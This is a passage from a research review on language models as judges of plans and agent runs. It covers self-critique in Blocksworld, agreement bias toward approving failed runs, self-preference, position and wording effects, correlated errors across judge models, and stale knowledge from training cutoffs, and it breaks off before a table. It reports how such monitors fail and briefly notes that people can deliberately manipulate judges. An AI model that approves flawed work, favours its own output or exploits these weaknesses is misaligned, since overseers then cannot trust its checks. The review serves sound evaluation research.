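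Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict had mixed results. In the Game of 24, its accuracy as a judge rose from 87% to 99%, and the loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier. Checking was far easier than solving there once the model wrote out its working, but writing it out took 17 times as much output. In Blocksworld, false acceptances fell from 64 to 26, but false rejections rose from 24 to 37, and the loop solved 53% of problems instead of 55%. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 still rejected 75 of the 103 valid plans.

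*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often failed to locate an error in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in Blocksworld, where it repaired plans well when VAL identified the first error but rarely found that error itself.

### A judge that follows a procedure

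The best evidence that self-critique can work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and judge. The judge received the formal definition of the domain and a fixed procedure. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, check that they held, apply the action and write down the resulting state. Planning and judging repeated for up to ten rounds.

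The table compares this judge with VAL in the same role. The last column gives the share of VAL's improvement that the judge achieved.

| Domain | No check | Self-critique | VAL | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | All |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
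| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

The judge nearly matched VAL on the easier problems but fell behind on the harder ones. Mini-Grid is the domain closest to robotics, since a robot has to navigate rooms and use keys. The gain of about 4 points on its hard version is no larger than the margin of error on either score.

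On Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had failed completely, Gemini's judge did as well as VAL, within the margin of error. This suggests that misleading names don't necessarily make a judge's verdicts unreliable. Scores reached only about 37% because the planner often failed to find a valid plan, even with VAL's help.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the judge's instructions and tested the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, where a single attempt succeeded about 56% of the time. With full instructions, the loop solved 79.5% of the problems. Removing the domain definition lowered this to 74.4%, and also removing the three-step procedure lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt asked only for a chain of thought about the plan, the loop solved 57.5%, little better than a single attempt.

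A plausible explanation is that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. A judge that goes straight to a verdict can therefore do little to track the blocks, while one that writes down every state does roughly the same computation as VAL. If that is right, a language model benefits from how easy checking is only when the prompt makes it carry out the check.

The number of calls to the model supports this reading. Each round takes two calls, one to write the plan and one to judge it. The loop averaged about three rounds per problem with full instructions and 1.7 with the weakest ones, so the poorly instructed judge approved plans sooner. Even with the fuller prompts, Bohnet and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors were false acceptances and that false rejections were very rare. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's problem was false rejections,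 so whether a judge tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject plans can depend on the model, the prompt and the domain.

The study is limited evidence for zero-shot verification. On the smaller Blocksworld set, the judge's prompt contained eight worked examples, which the researchers had screened with a formal validator, and its final verdict was the majority of five. On the larger set, however, a judge without examples did as well as one with them when neither used voting. The method also improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

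Household judges rarely receive such instructions. Hariharan and colleagues, for example, do not ask their judge for the preconditions or the state after each step. The Blocksworld results suggest that asking for both would help the judge catch missing steps that stop a plan from running. It would help less with redundant steps, like the detour with the spoon.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

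Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, so they might track states without a special prompt. Most published tests measure how well they write plans, and the results are mixed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) ran a preliminary test of OpenAI's o1 on Blocksworld and its Mystery version, treating reasoning models as a new class. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) concluded that even the best models it tested "do not achieve robust planning" on robotic tasks. A paper published a few months later was titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

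How well models write plans also depends on the test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) described tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write a complete plan, but only 40% when it had to act step by step and one impossible action ended the attempt. Adding a critic did not improve on an agent that just alternated between reasoning and acting. The four models tested included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

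The same systems recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. Recognising an unsolvable task differs from checking a plan because it requires ruling out every possible plan. According to the argument from computation, this should be hard.

Kumar and Cohen also tested self-critique as a way to write better plans, and found it no more effective than making extra attempts. On a small grid with two rooms, DeepSeek V3 reached the goal in 44% of cases after five rounds of criticising and revising its own route, and in 45% with a majority vote over five separate attempts.

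Evidence about checking plans is more limited. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about actions, their effects and plans, compared o1 with the best ordinary language models of the time. o1 did no better on yes-or-no questions, which most resemble a judge's verdict, but notably better on multiple-choice questions. *ACPBench* cautions that the comparison is not even-handed, and its averages cover seven tasks, so they do not show how well the models validate plans in particular. The newer models in Wang and colleagues' study still raised many false alarms on household material.

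It is therefore still unclear whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can judge plans as reliably as a sound verifier. Better planning does not settle the question, as the calculation for the loop showed. It may even make faulty plans harder to detect, because the few that a strong planner still writes are likely to be more convincing than random faulty plans.

### Plans that no program can fully check

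VAL is an ideal standard for block puzzles, but a verifier can't be sound for a real home because no complete formal model of the home exists. Li and colleagues make this point about travel planning, where a program can check a timetable for clashes, but a good itinerary also has to meet unwritten expectations, such as not visiting the same attraction twice. Household plans do too, such as putting the frozen food away before the tins.

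For such plans, the realistic alternative to a language-model judge is often a partial set of rules or no check at all. In the TEACh experiment, even the weakest language model caught far more faulty steps than the rule-based program.

Stechly and colleagues accept that some tasks have no formal standard of correctness. They argue that formal problems are still informative, because any other reasoning task must contain parts that need the same abilities. Judging a plan for making coffee, for example, includes working out whether the robot's hand is empty. They expect real applications to combine several partial critics, each checking what it can. A language model could be the critic for matters of common sense, provided it is reliable there.

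Li and colleagues suggest giving the model the easier job of comparing unfinished plans and saying which is closer to a good solution. A search program can use such rankings even if they are sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that models are "much better" at this than at producing correct plans, but the scores vary. In course scheduling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the better of two plans about 74% of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 stayed near or below the 50% expected by chance. For travel plans, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 55% and 58%, and in their discussion Li and colleagues call the models' ranking of two travel plans poor. Singhi and colleagues used a model to choose between actions in household simulators, and it too helped only after training.

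## Systematic biases in a judge's verdicts

A judge is biased when its errors tend to go in one direction. A judge biased toward approval would pass the coffee plan with the dirty mug nearly every time. A judge that errs at random might pass it on one reading and reject it on the next, and over many verdicts such errors tend to cancel out. As a judge, GPT-4 rejected almost every valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld, but when it judged its own plans in ordinary Blocksworld, most of its errors were approvals of invalid plans.

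A strict or lenient threshold can look like a bias. Suppose a judge scores plans from 1 to 10 and approves any that reach 7. Raising the threshold to 9 would reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. If good plans usually score higher than bad ones, an engineer can correct leniency this way, but if the judge gives almost everything a 10, moving the threshold changes few verdicts. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest of three judges and disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.1% of verdicts. This doesn't show which of the two is biased, because that requires comparing their verdicts with correct answers.

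Andrade and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the true outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the judge's verdict and averaging the result over all runs. If SR is the agent's success rate, TPR the share of successes that the judge recognises and TNR the share of failures that it recognises, this comes to

bias = (1 − SR)(1 − TNR) − SR(1 − TPR)

or false acceptances minus false rejections, each as a share of all runs. A value near zero can hide many errors that cancel. The value also depends on the agent. A judge that gets 80% of successes and 80% of failures right has a bias of 0 if half the runs succeed, but 0.12 if only a fifth do. The two separate rates are therefore more informative than their combination.

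Researchers have measured several biases, mostly on material other than robot plans.

| Bias | Direction of the error | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | Toward approving flawed behaviour | Web and desktop agents, feedback on code; indirectly, household steps |
| Self-preference | Toward output from the judge's own model or model family | Text |
| Position bias | Toward an option because of its place in the prompt | Text and images |
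| Wording effects | Toward the answer that the phrasing suggests | Text, software agents, block-stacking plans |
| Shared errors | Toward mistakes that the judge would also make | Multiple-choice questions and other text |

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured self-preference, position bias or shared errors on written robot plans.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues tested judges on about 1,300 runs by software agents. The tasks came from VisualWebArena, which imitates shopping, classified-advert and forum websites, and OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. The web agent completed 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent 22%. Scripts that read each environment's internal state determined the correct verdicts. The judges chose between success, partial success and failure, and the researchers counted partial success as failure.

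The 14 judge configurations recognised 80–96% of the successes but only 34–78% of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Lite recognised the fewest failures, and GPT-5 with thinking switched on recognised the most, along with 86% of the successes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and since the strongest of them did best, current ones may well do better.

In one web task, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. It put the first search result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or paying. The judge wrote that the agent had completed every necessary step. A judge that explains its verdict can evidently justify a flawed run as easily as criticize it.

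Changes to the prompt helped only a little. On the web tasks, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason before giving its verdict raised the share of failures it recognised from 44% to 47%. Adding evaluation criteria written for the benchmark raised it to 53%, but the share of successes recognised fell to 83%. Removing the option of partial success lowered failure recognition to 36%, perhaps because judges use that option for runs they would otherwise approve. Across 28 scoring templates, judges called an average of 70% of runs successes, against an expected 57%. The paper does not explain why this expected figure differs from the web agent's 47%. Judges almost never chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

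Part of this bias behaves like a lenient threshold, but correcting it took repeated verdicts and several hundred labelled runs from the same environment. Andrade and colleagues asked the judge for a confidence score and found that 74% of scores fell in the top tenth of the scale. They then used 605 runs with known outcomes to calibrate the scores, which means mapping them to realistic probabilities. Recognition of failures rose only from 37% to 40%, because calibration cannot separate runs with the same score. Calibration worked better when they collected eight verdicts per run and used the share of approvals as the score. Compared with a simple majority of the eight, this raised the share of failures recognised from 40% to 68% but lowered the share of successes recognised from 93% to 77%.

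Judges miss more failures when the failed run looks convincing. On desktop runs of up to 10 steps, three judges recognised an average of 41% of failures, compared with 89% on runs of more than 30 steps. In most of the long runs in this test, the agent had obviously gone wrong, for instance by repeatedly opening irrelevant programs. Failures by a stronger agent were also harder to recognise. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 42% of failures by a GPT-4o agent, but only 28% of those by a stronger agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

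Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a similar imbalance in a text-only task. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

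The TEACh experiment offers indirect evidence that judges of household steps err toward approval. In a single pass, all four judges had more missed faults than wrong flags. The direction of the errors varies, however. In the loop with DeepSeek-R1 as planner, o4-mini's wrong flags outnumbered its missed faults, and the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested raised many false alarms.

The instructions may explain some of these differences. A prompt to find faulty steps invites objections, while a prompt to judge whether an agent succeeded may invite approval, but none of these studies compared the two on the same material. Andrade and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias comes from training, partly because models learn from human ratings and may confuse what pleases a rater with what is true.

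### Why more votes from the same judge do not help

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it for several verdicts on the same run and take the majority. Whether this works depends on the probability p that a single verdict is right. A majority of nine independent verdicts is right 73% of the time if p is 0.6, but only 27% of the time if p is 0.4. Voting favors the verdict the judge gives most often, so it reduces random error but makes a bias more consistent.

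In the study by Andrade and colleagues, a single verdict on a failed web run was right 48% of the time on average. Taking the majority of eight verdicts barely changed the share of failures recognised, from 47% to 48% on web tasks and from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks. An average near one half could mean that the judge recognised the same half of the failures every time and always missed the rest, in which case more votes would make no difference.

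### Writing down expectations before looking

Agreement bias is odd because judges often know what a good run should include. When asked how to buy the cheapest product in a category, the same kind of model says to sort by price. *Self-grounded verification*, the remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, separates that knowledge from the verdict:

1. The model receives the task and the initial screenshot, and describes how people typically accomplish such a task. It does not see what the agent did.
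2. The model receives its own description together with the full run, and gives a verdict.

For the coffee task, the first step might produce a list that includes washing the mug if it is dirty. The second step would then compare the run with that list, making the missing wash harder to overlook. The coffee example is hypothetical; the experiments used websites, desktop programs and a robot arm.

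| Judge | Successes recognised, plain → self-grounded | Failures recognised, plain → self-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

The method seems to work because it separates writing the expectations from giving the verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did both in a single response, it recognised 49% of failed web runs, hardly more than the plain judge's 47%. Splitting the response into two calls with almost the same wording raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. A judge that has already seen the run tends to write expectations that fit it. Giving the plain judge access to web search did not help.

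The method makes verdicts stricter, so the judge also rejects more runs that the scripts count as successes. Some of these rejections are defensible. If an agent buys the first product it finds and that product happens to be the cheapest, a script may accept the run, while the judge objects that the agent never checked whether it was the cheapest. Other rejections are plain mistakes. One user would have accepted an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge insisted on the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to comply.

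Andrade and colleagues also used the judge to supervise agents during their tasks. On the web tasks, completion rose from 45% without a judge to 46% with the plain judge and 54% with the self-grounded one. The self-grounded judge wrongly objected to successful work in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure as a result. The agent with the self-grounded judge used 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the plain judge.

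The low rate of harm may not carry over to robots. An agent on a shopping site can return to the search page and check a price again, but a robot that responds to a mistaken objection may pour away a good cup of coffee.

### The test on a robot arm

The only embodied part of the study used a simulated arm from *robomimic*, a collection of manipulation tasks. The arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a tool on it. A controller trained on expert demonstrations generated the movements. Every 20 time steps, the judge compared images of the scene with the task description. If it found that the run was off track, the controller generated new movements.

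| Set-up | At least one part completed | Both parts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 68% | 24% |
| Plain judge | 78% | 16% |
| Self-grounded judge | 72% | 32% |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the plain judge's low rate of full completion to agreement bias. They argue that the judge helped the arm finish the first part of the task but then approved flawed behaviour when it should have called for new movements.

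The evidence for this is weak, because each percentage comes from only 50 runs. The robot fully completed 16 runs with the self-grounded judge and 12 with no judge, a gap of 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. The gap between the two judges is twice as large but still just short of conventional statistical significance. The controller also generated new movements about as often with the plain judge as with no judge (89 times against 88), so it's unclear how the plain judge could have caused the drop in full completions from 24% to 16%. The paper does not report how many failures and successes either judge recognised on the robot, which would have tested the explanation directly.

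The result also applies more to execution failures than to planning failures, because the judge in this test looked at a scene and decided whether the arm was on track, without reading a plan.

### What the bias does to a batch of runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its tasks, and a judge has GPT-5's plain rates, correctly identifying 86% of successes and 78% of failures. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge approves 344 of the 400 successes and 132 of the 600 failures. It therefore approves 47.6% of all runs, and 28% of those it approves are failures.

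That share depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds, even though the judge stays the same.

| Runs that succeed | Runs that the judge approves | Failures among approved runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 70% |
| 40% | 47.6% | 28% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 6% |

If a team keeps only approved runs as training data, the robots that fail most often get the data with the highest share of failures. With the self-grounded rates of 85% and 87%, that share would fall from 28% to 19% for a robot that succeeds 40% of the time.

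The judge also makes robots' success rates look more alike than they are. When the true success rate rises from 40% to 50%, the approval rate rises only from 47.6% to 54%, so a 10-point improvement appears as 6.4 points. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this.

These calculations assume that the judge's rates stay fixed as the agent changes, but in the results from the software agents, failures by stronger agents were harder to recognise. The figure of 6% in the last row is therefore probably too optimistic.

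### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) is an influential early study of self-preference. According to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), it found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own text to some extent, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text.

A judge can favour its own output for reasons other than bias. The output may be better, or the question may be so hard that the judge cannot recognise an error in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as present only if a judge chooses its own inferior answer more often than a similarly inferior answer from another model of comparable ability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends the question to model families and also treats adjusting for quality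 as central.

The experiment that most resembles robot planning is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models selected sets of constraints for a story from a shared pool, then judged the selections. A selection has no writing style, though it still carries traces of the model that made it. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after controls for quality and severity. Scores rose when a label described the selection as the judge's own and fell when a label attributed it to another model, whether or not the label was true.

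A plan in the TEACh format is also a selection from a shared pool, since every planner has to use the same actions, such as PickUp and Place. If the result carries over, self-preference should be weak when a judge receives a bare list of actions and stronger when the prompt presents the list as the judge's own earlier work. A researcher could easily test this by submitting the same plan both ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference on text, suggests agent tasks for further research.

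### Order and wording

A judge that compares several options may favour one because of its position. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two images, then swapped the order. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model tested, differed by 30.2 percentage points between the two orders. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that ranked four images put the first one at the top in 52.5% of cases. Every image appeared in every position equally often, so a model without a position preference would have done so in 25%. The preference persisted when the labels changed and when the model had to make a single choice instead of a ranking.

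Position bias is strongest when the options are of similar quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A standard check is to swap the order of the options and see whether the verdict stays the same.

A judge that reads only one household plan cannot show this kind of position bias, because it has no other options to compare. The bias could arise when a model picks the best of several next actions, as in the household simulators of Singhi and colleagues, or compares two robots. *R2S-Eval* (2026), for example, has a model compare pairs of robot videos and ranks the controllers from the results. If one controller's video always came first, the ranking could partly reflect the order of the videos.

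Wording can also push a verdict in one direction. The same survey describes an experiment in which models' answers to logically equivalent questions shifted toward words such as "more" or "less" when the question contained them. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect but did not remove it. For plans, the clearest case of sensitivity to wording is still GPT-4's sharp decline as a judge in Mystery Blocksworld. Judges of household plans have not undergone a comparable test, which would present the same plan once as PickUp(Mug) and once as "grasp the cup".

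Besides these accidental effects, people can deliberately manipulate a judge. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) lists this risk among the general concerns about language models as judges.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

A possible remedy for many of these problems is to use a different model as the judge. The argument is that a planner leaves out a step because of a gap in its knowledge or reasoning, and that a model from another company, having been trained differently, has different gaps and so will catch many of the steps the planner left out.

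The argument depends on how different the gaps are. Suppose two judges each pass a faulty plan with probability f. If their errors are independent, both pass it with probability f². If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

If each judge passes 30% of faulty plans (f = 0.3), two independent judges would both pass 9% of them. With a correlation of 0.56, both would pass 21%. With perfect correlation, both would pass 30%, so the second judge would catch no faulty plans that the first had missed.

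*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would have produced 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

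They then used models as judges of one another. Each judge marked an answer as correct if it matched its own, so it approved wrong answers whenever both models had made the same mistake. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. They also underestimated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A household judge could fail in the same way. If the planner omits emptying the rinsed mug and the judge's own plan would omit it too, the judge has no basis for flagging the missing step.

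More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 errors. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40).

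A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges based on five smaller models had a correlation (ρ) of only 0.21, but it is still equivalent to just 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

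Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges amounted to 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel. The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and took the majority opinion of 100 people as correct. But most of the gap between the panel and independent judges remained after accounting for how hard each item was.

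Other results favour a second model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to approve solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that a check by a model from another family often helps more than a self-check. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that using just two judges gave less biased ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of text, on average, than using one. The benefit was larger when the judges also differed in settings such as the prompt.

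These findings are compatible with judges making correlated errors. A panel can average out its members' individual biases, such as one model's unusual strictness, but not a bias they all share. Using a judge from a different model family than the planner avoids the weakness models have when judging their own reasoning, but the judge will still make the mistakes common to most models.

Agreement bias appears to be shared across model families. Andrade and colleagues found it even when judge and agent came from different families, and conclude that choosing a different model as judge is not enough to avoid it. One comparison in their appendix involves two agents of nearly equal strength. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63% of failures by an agent from its own family, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and also 63% of failures by an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

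Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent verdicts, but not necessarily more accurate ones. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

For robot plans, the relevant measure is how often a judge misses a particular planner's faults. The TEACh experiment cannot measure this because its action sequences came from people. A direct test would take faulty plans from several planners, match them for difficulty, and compare how many each judge misses when it is the same model as the planner, a different model from the same family, or a model from another family.

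A team that uses several judges also has to decide how many objections should stop a plan. Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges on code feedback and found that a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Fewer than four judges objected to more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

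## What a knowledge cutoff does to a judge's verdicts

Adding more judges doesn't help if they all lack the same fact. If a manufacturer recalled a coffee machine last week, the recall can't be in the training data of any model trained before then, and a panel of ten may be as likely as a single judge to approve switching the machine on. Hariharan and colleagues suggest connecting the judge to external knowledge bases but did not test this.

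### Stated and effective cutoffs

The stated cutoff is the date a developer publishes as the end of a model's training data. The effective cutoff is the date when the model's knowledge of a particular subject stops, and it can differ between subjects.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff and a way to estimate it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they computed a model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Perplexity is often almost as low in neighboring months, so the estimate indicates a period more than an exact date.

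Three models trained on a collection with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia were most familiar with that month's versions of the articles, which matched their documentation. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model was most familiar with versions from around 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to web crawls. A new crawl picks up many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly.

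These models are several generations old, and developers may have improved their training data since. But the same thing could happen to a safety rule. When a manufacturer revises a manual, the old text remains on resellers' pages and forums, so a judge's training data may contain the new rule once and the old one many times.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from a model's answers to time-sensitive questions. It estimates that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ended around September 2023, although the developer stated a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. A judge's answer about its own cutoff can therefore be wrong by years. The model also continued to attempt questions about later events instead of declining them.

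A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the stated date may cover only the main training data, while user feedback collected later adds some newer information. The release date is the only firm upper limit, provided that the developer does not later add facts to the model's standing instructions.

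### Three kinds of missing knowledge

A language model judging robot plans can lack a fact for reasons unrelated to its knowledge cutoff. One way to tell whether the cutoff is the cause is to ask whether a model trained on newer public text would know the fact.

| What the judge does not know | Would newer training data help? | What could supply the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer has recalled this coffee machine | Yes, if the notice is public and the training data includes it | A recall register or current manual |
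| This household keeps its mugs above the sink | No | A map or inventory of the home |
| Someone moved the mug to the bedroom this morning | No | A camera, a simulator or a state record |

Only the recall is a cutoff problem. The mugs may have been kept above the sink for ten years, but nobody published that. Even a model that finished training last night would have no record that a mug had recently been moved. If a judge assumes that the mug is on the counter and passes PickUp(Mug), the verdict is wrong because the judge has no access to the room.

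A judge model's training data may lack a new robot command. If the robot's maker documents the command publicly, a later model may learn it. If a laboratory adds the command to its own robot and tells nobody, the command is missing because it is private, however new it is, so retraining would not help. Listing the robot's current commands in the prompt would solve the problem in both cases.

### Rejecting what is new and approving what has become unsafe

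Outdated knowledge can lead a judge to reject a valid action. For example, an update might give the robot a new command, Descale(CoffeeMachine), which the machine now needs before it will brew. A judge whose training data predates the command may mark it for removal. If the planner then removes it, the plan will fail at the brewing step.

A knowledge cutoff can also lead a judge to approve an action that has become unsafe. If a coffee machine is recalled after the cutoff, ToggleOn(CoffeeMachine) becomes a hazard. This false acceptance is probably the harder error to prevent, because nothing in the plan's text points to the recall, whereas an unfamiliar command gives the judge a reason to hesitate or look something up. A system that searches only when the judge asks would therefore tend to miss the hazard.

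Testing a judge on plans for slicing bread would hardly reveal either error, because a judge with a five-year-old knowledge cutoff could do as well as a recently trained one.

None of the embodied experiments by Wang, Singhi, Andrade and their colleagues compared facts from before and after a judge's cutoff, so they provide no estimate of how much outdated knowledge worsens a judge's verdicts on robot plans. The closest evidence comes from quiz questions and technical documents.

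### When the judge disagrees with what it is given

Putting the missing fact in the prompt makes up for a knowledge cutoff only if the judge accepts a fact that contradicts its training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen models do this. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A judge that followed the instructions would have accepted candidates that matched the new reference and rejected those that matched the old one.

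On science questions where the false answer was drawn at random from other answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its largest drop on any of the four question sets was 2.8 percentage points. Reasoning seems to help, since Qwen-3-30B's accuracy on the same science questions fell by 49.3 points without a thinking mode and 13.8 with one.

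The errors resemble both effects of stale knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the candidate answer matched the new reference, where judges rejected correct answers. Some judges must also have approved answers that the reference contradicted. The correct verdict was rejection for half the test items, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2% on the science questions, so it must have approved at least 28% of the answers it should have rejected.

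Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, so a judge has some reason to reject them. GPT-4o's losses were smaller when the false answer was plausible, between 8.4 and 22.0 points. A changed fact in a robot's manual would usually be plausible too.

Losses were also smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have weaker priors about such facts and that their verdicts follow the reference more readily. It is unclear whether this would help with a product recall. A recall is new information, but it overturns an assumption that has been stable for decades, that a coffee machine is safe to switch on.

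A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason before answering raised that loss to 66.2 points, but helped when the replacements were plausible.

### Retrieval, manuals and lists of skills

Retrieval means that a program searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. For a robot plan, it might look up the manual pages and recall notices for each object and command, and give them to the judge with the plan.

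Giving a judge relevant facts can greatly improve its verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges on 500 pairs by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on faulty ones. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

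A reference plan would be less useful to a robot's judge than a manual. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps if it gives the only acceptable answer but does harm if it is one of many acceptable outputs. Most household goals allow many plans. A judge given one reference plan for making coffee might object to a robot that fetches the mug after switching the machine on, whereas the judge could learn from a manual whether the order matters.

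Manuals and registers also have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied how judges respond to these gaps, using internet standards, which are numbered documents whose publisher records when one replaces another. The judge read an answer that cited a standard and had to notice if a newer one had replaced it by the date in the question. It also received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no statement that one had replaced the other.

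When given a correct record of each cited document's status, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

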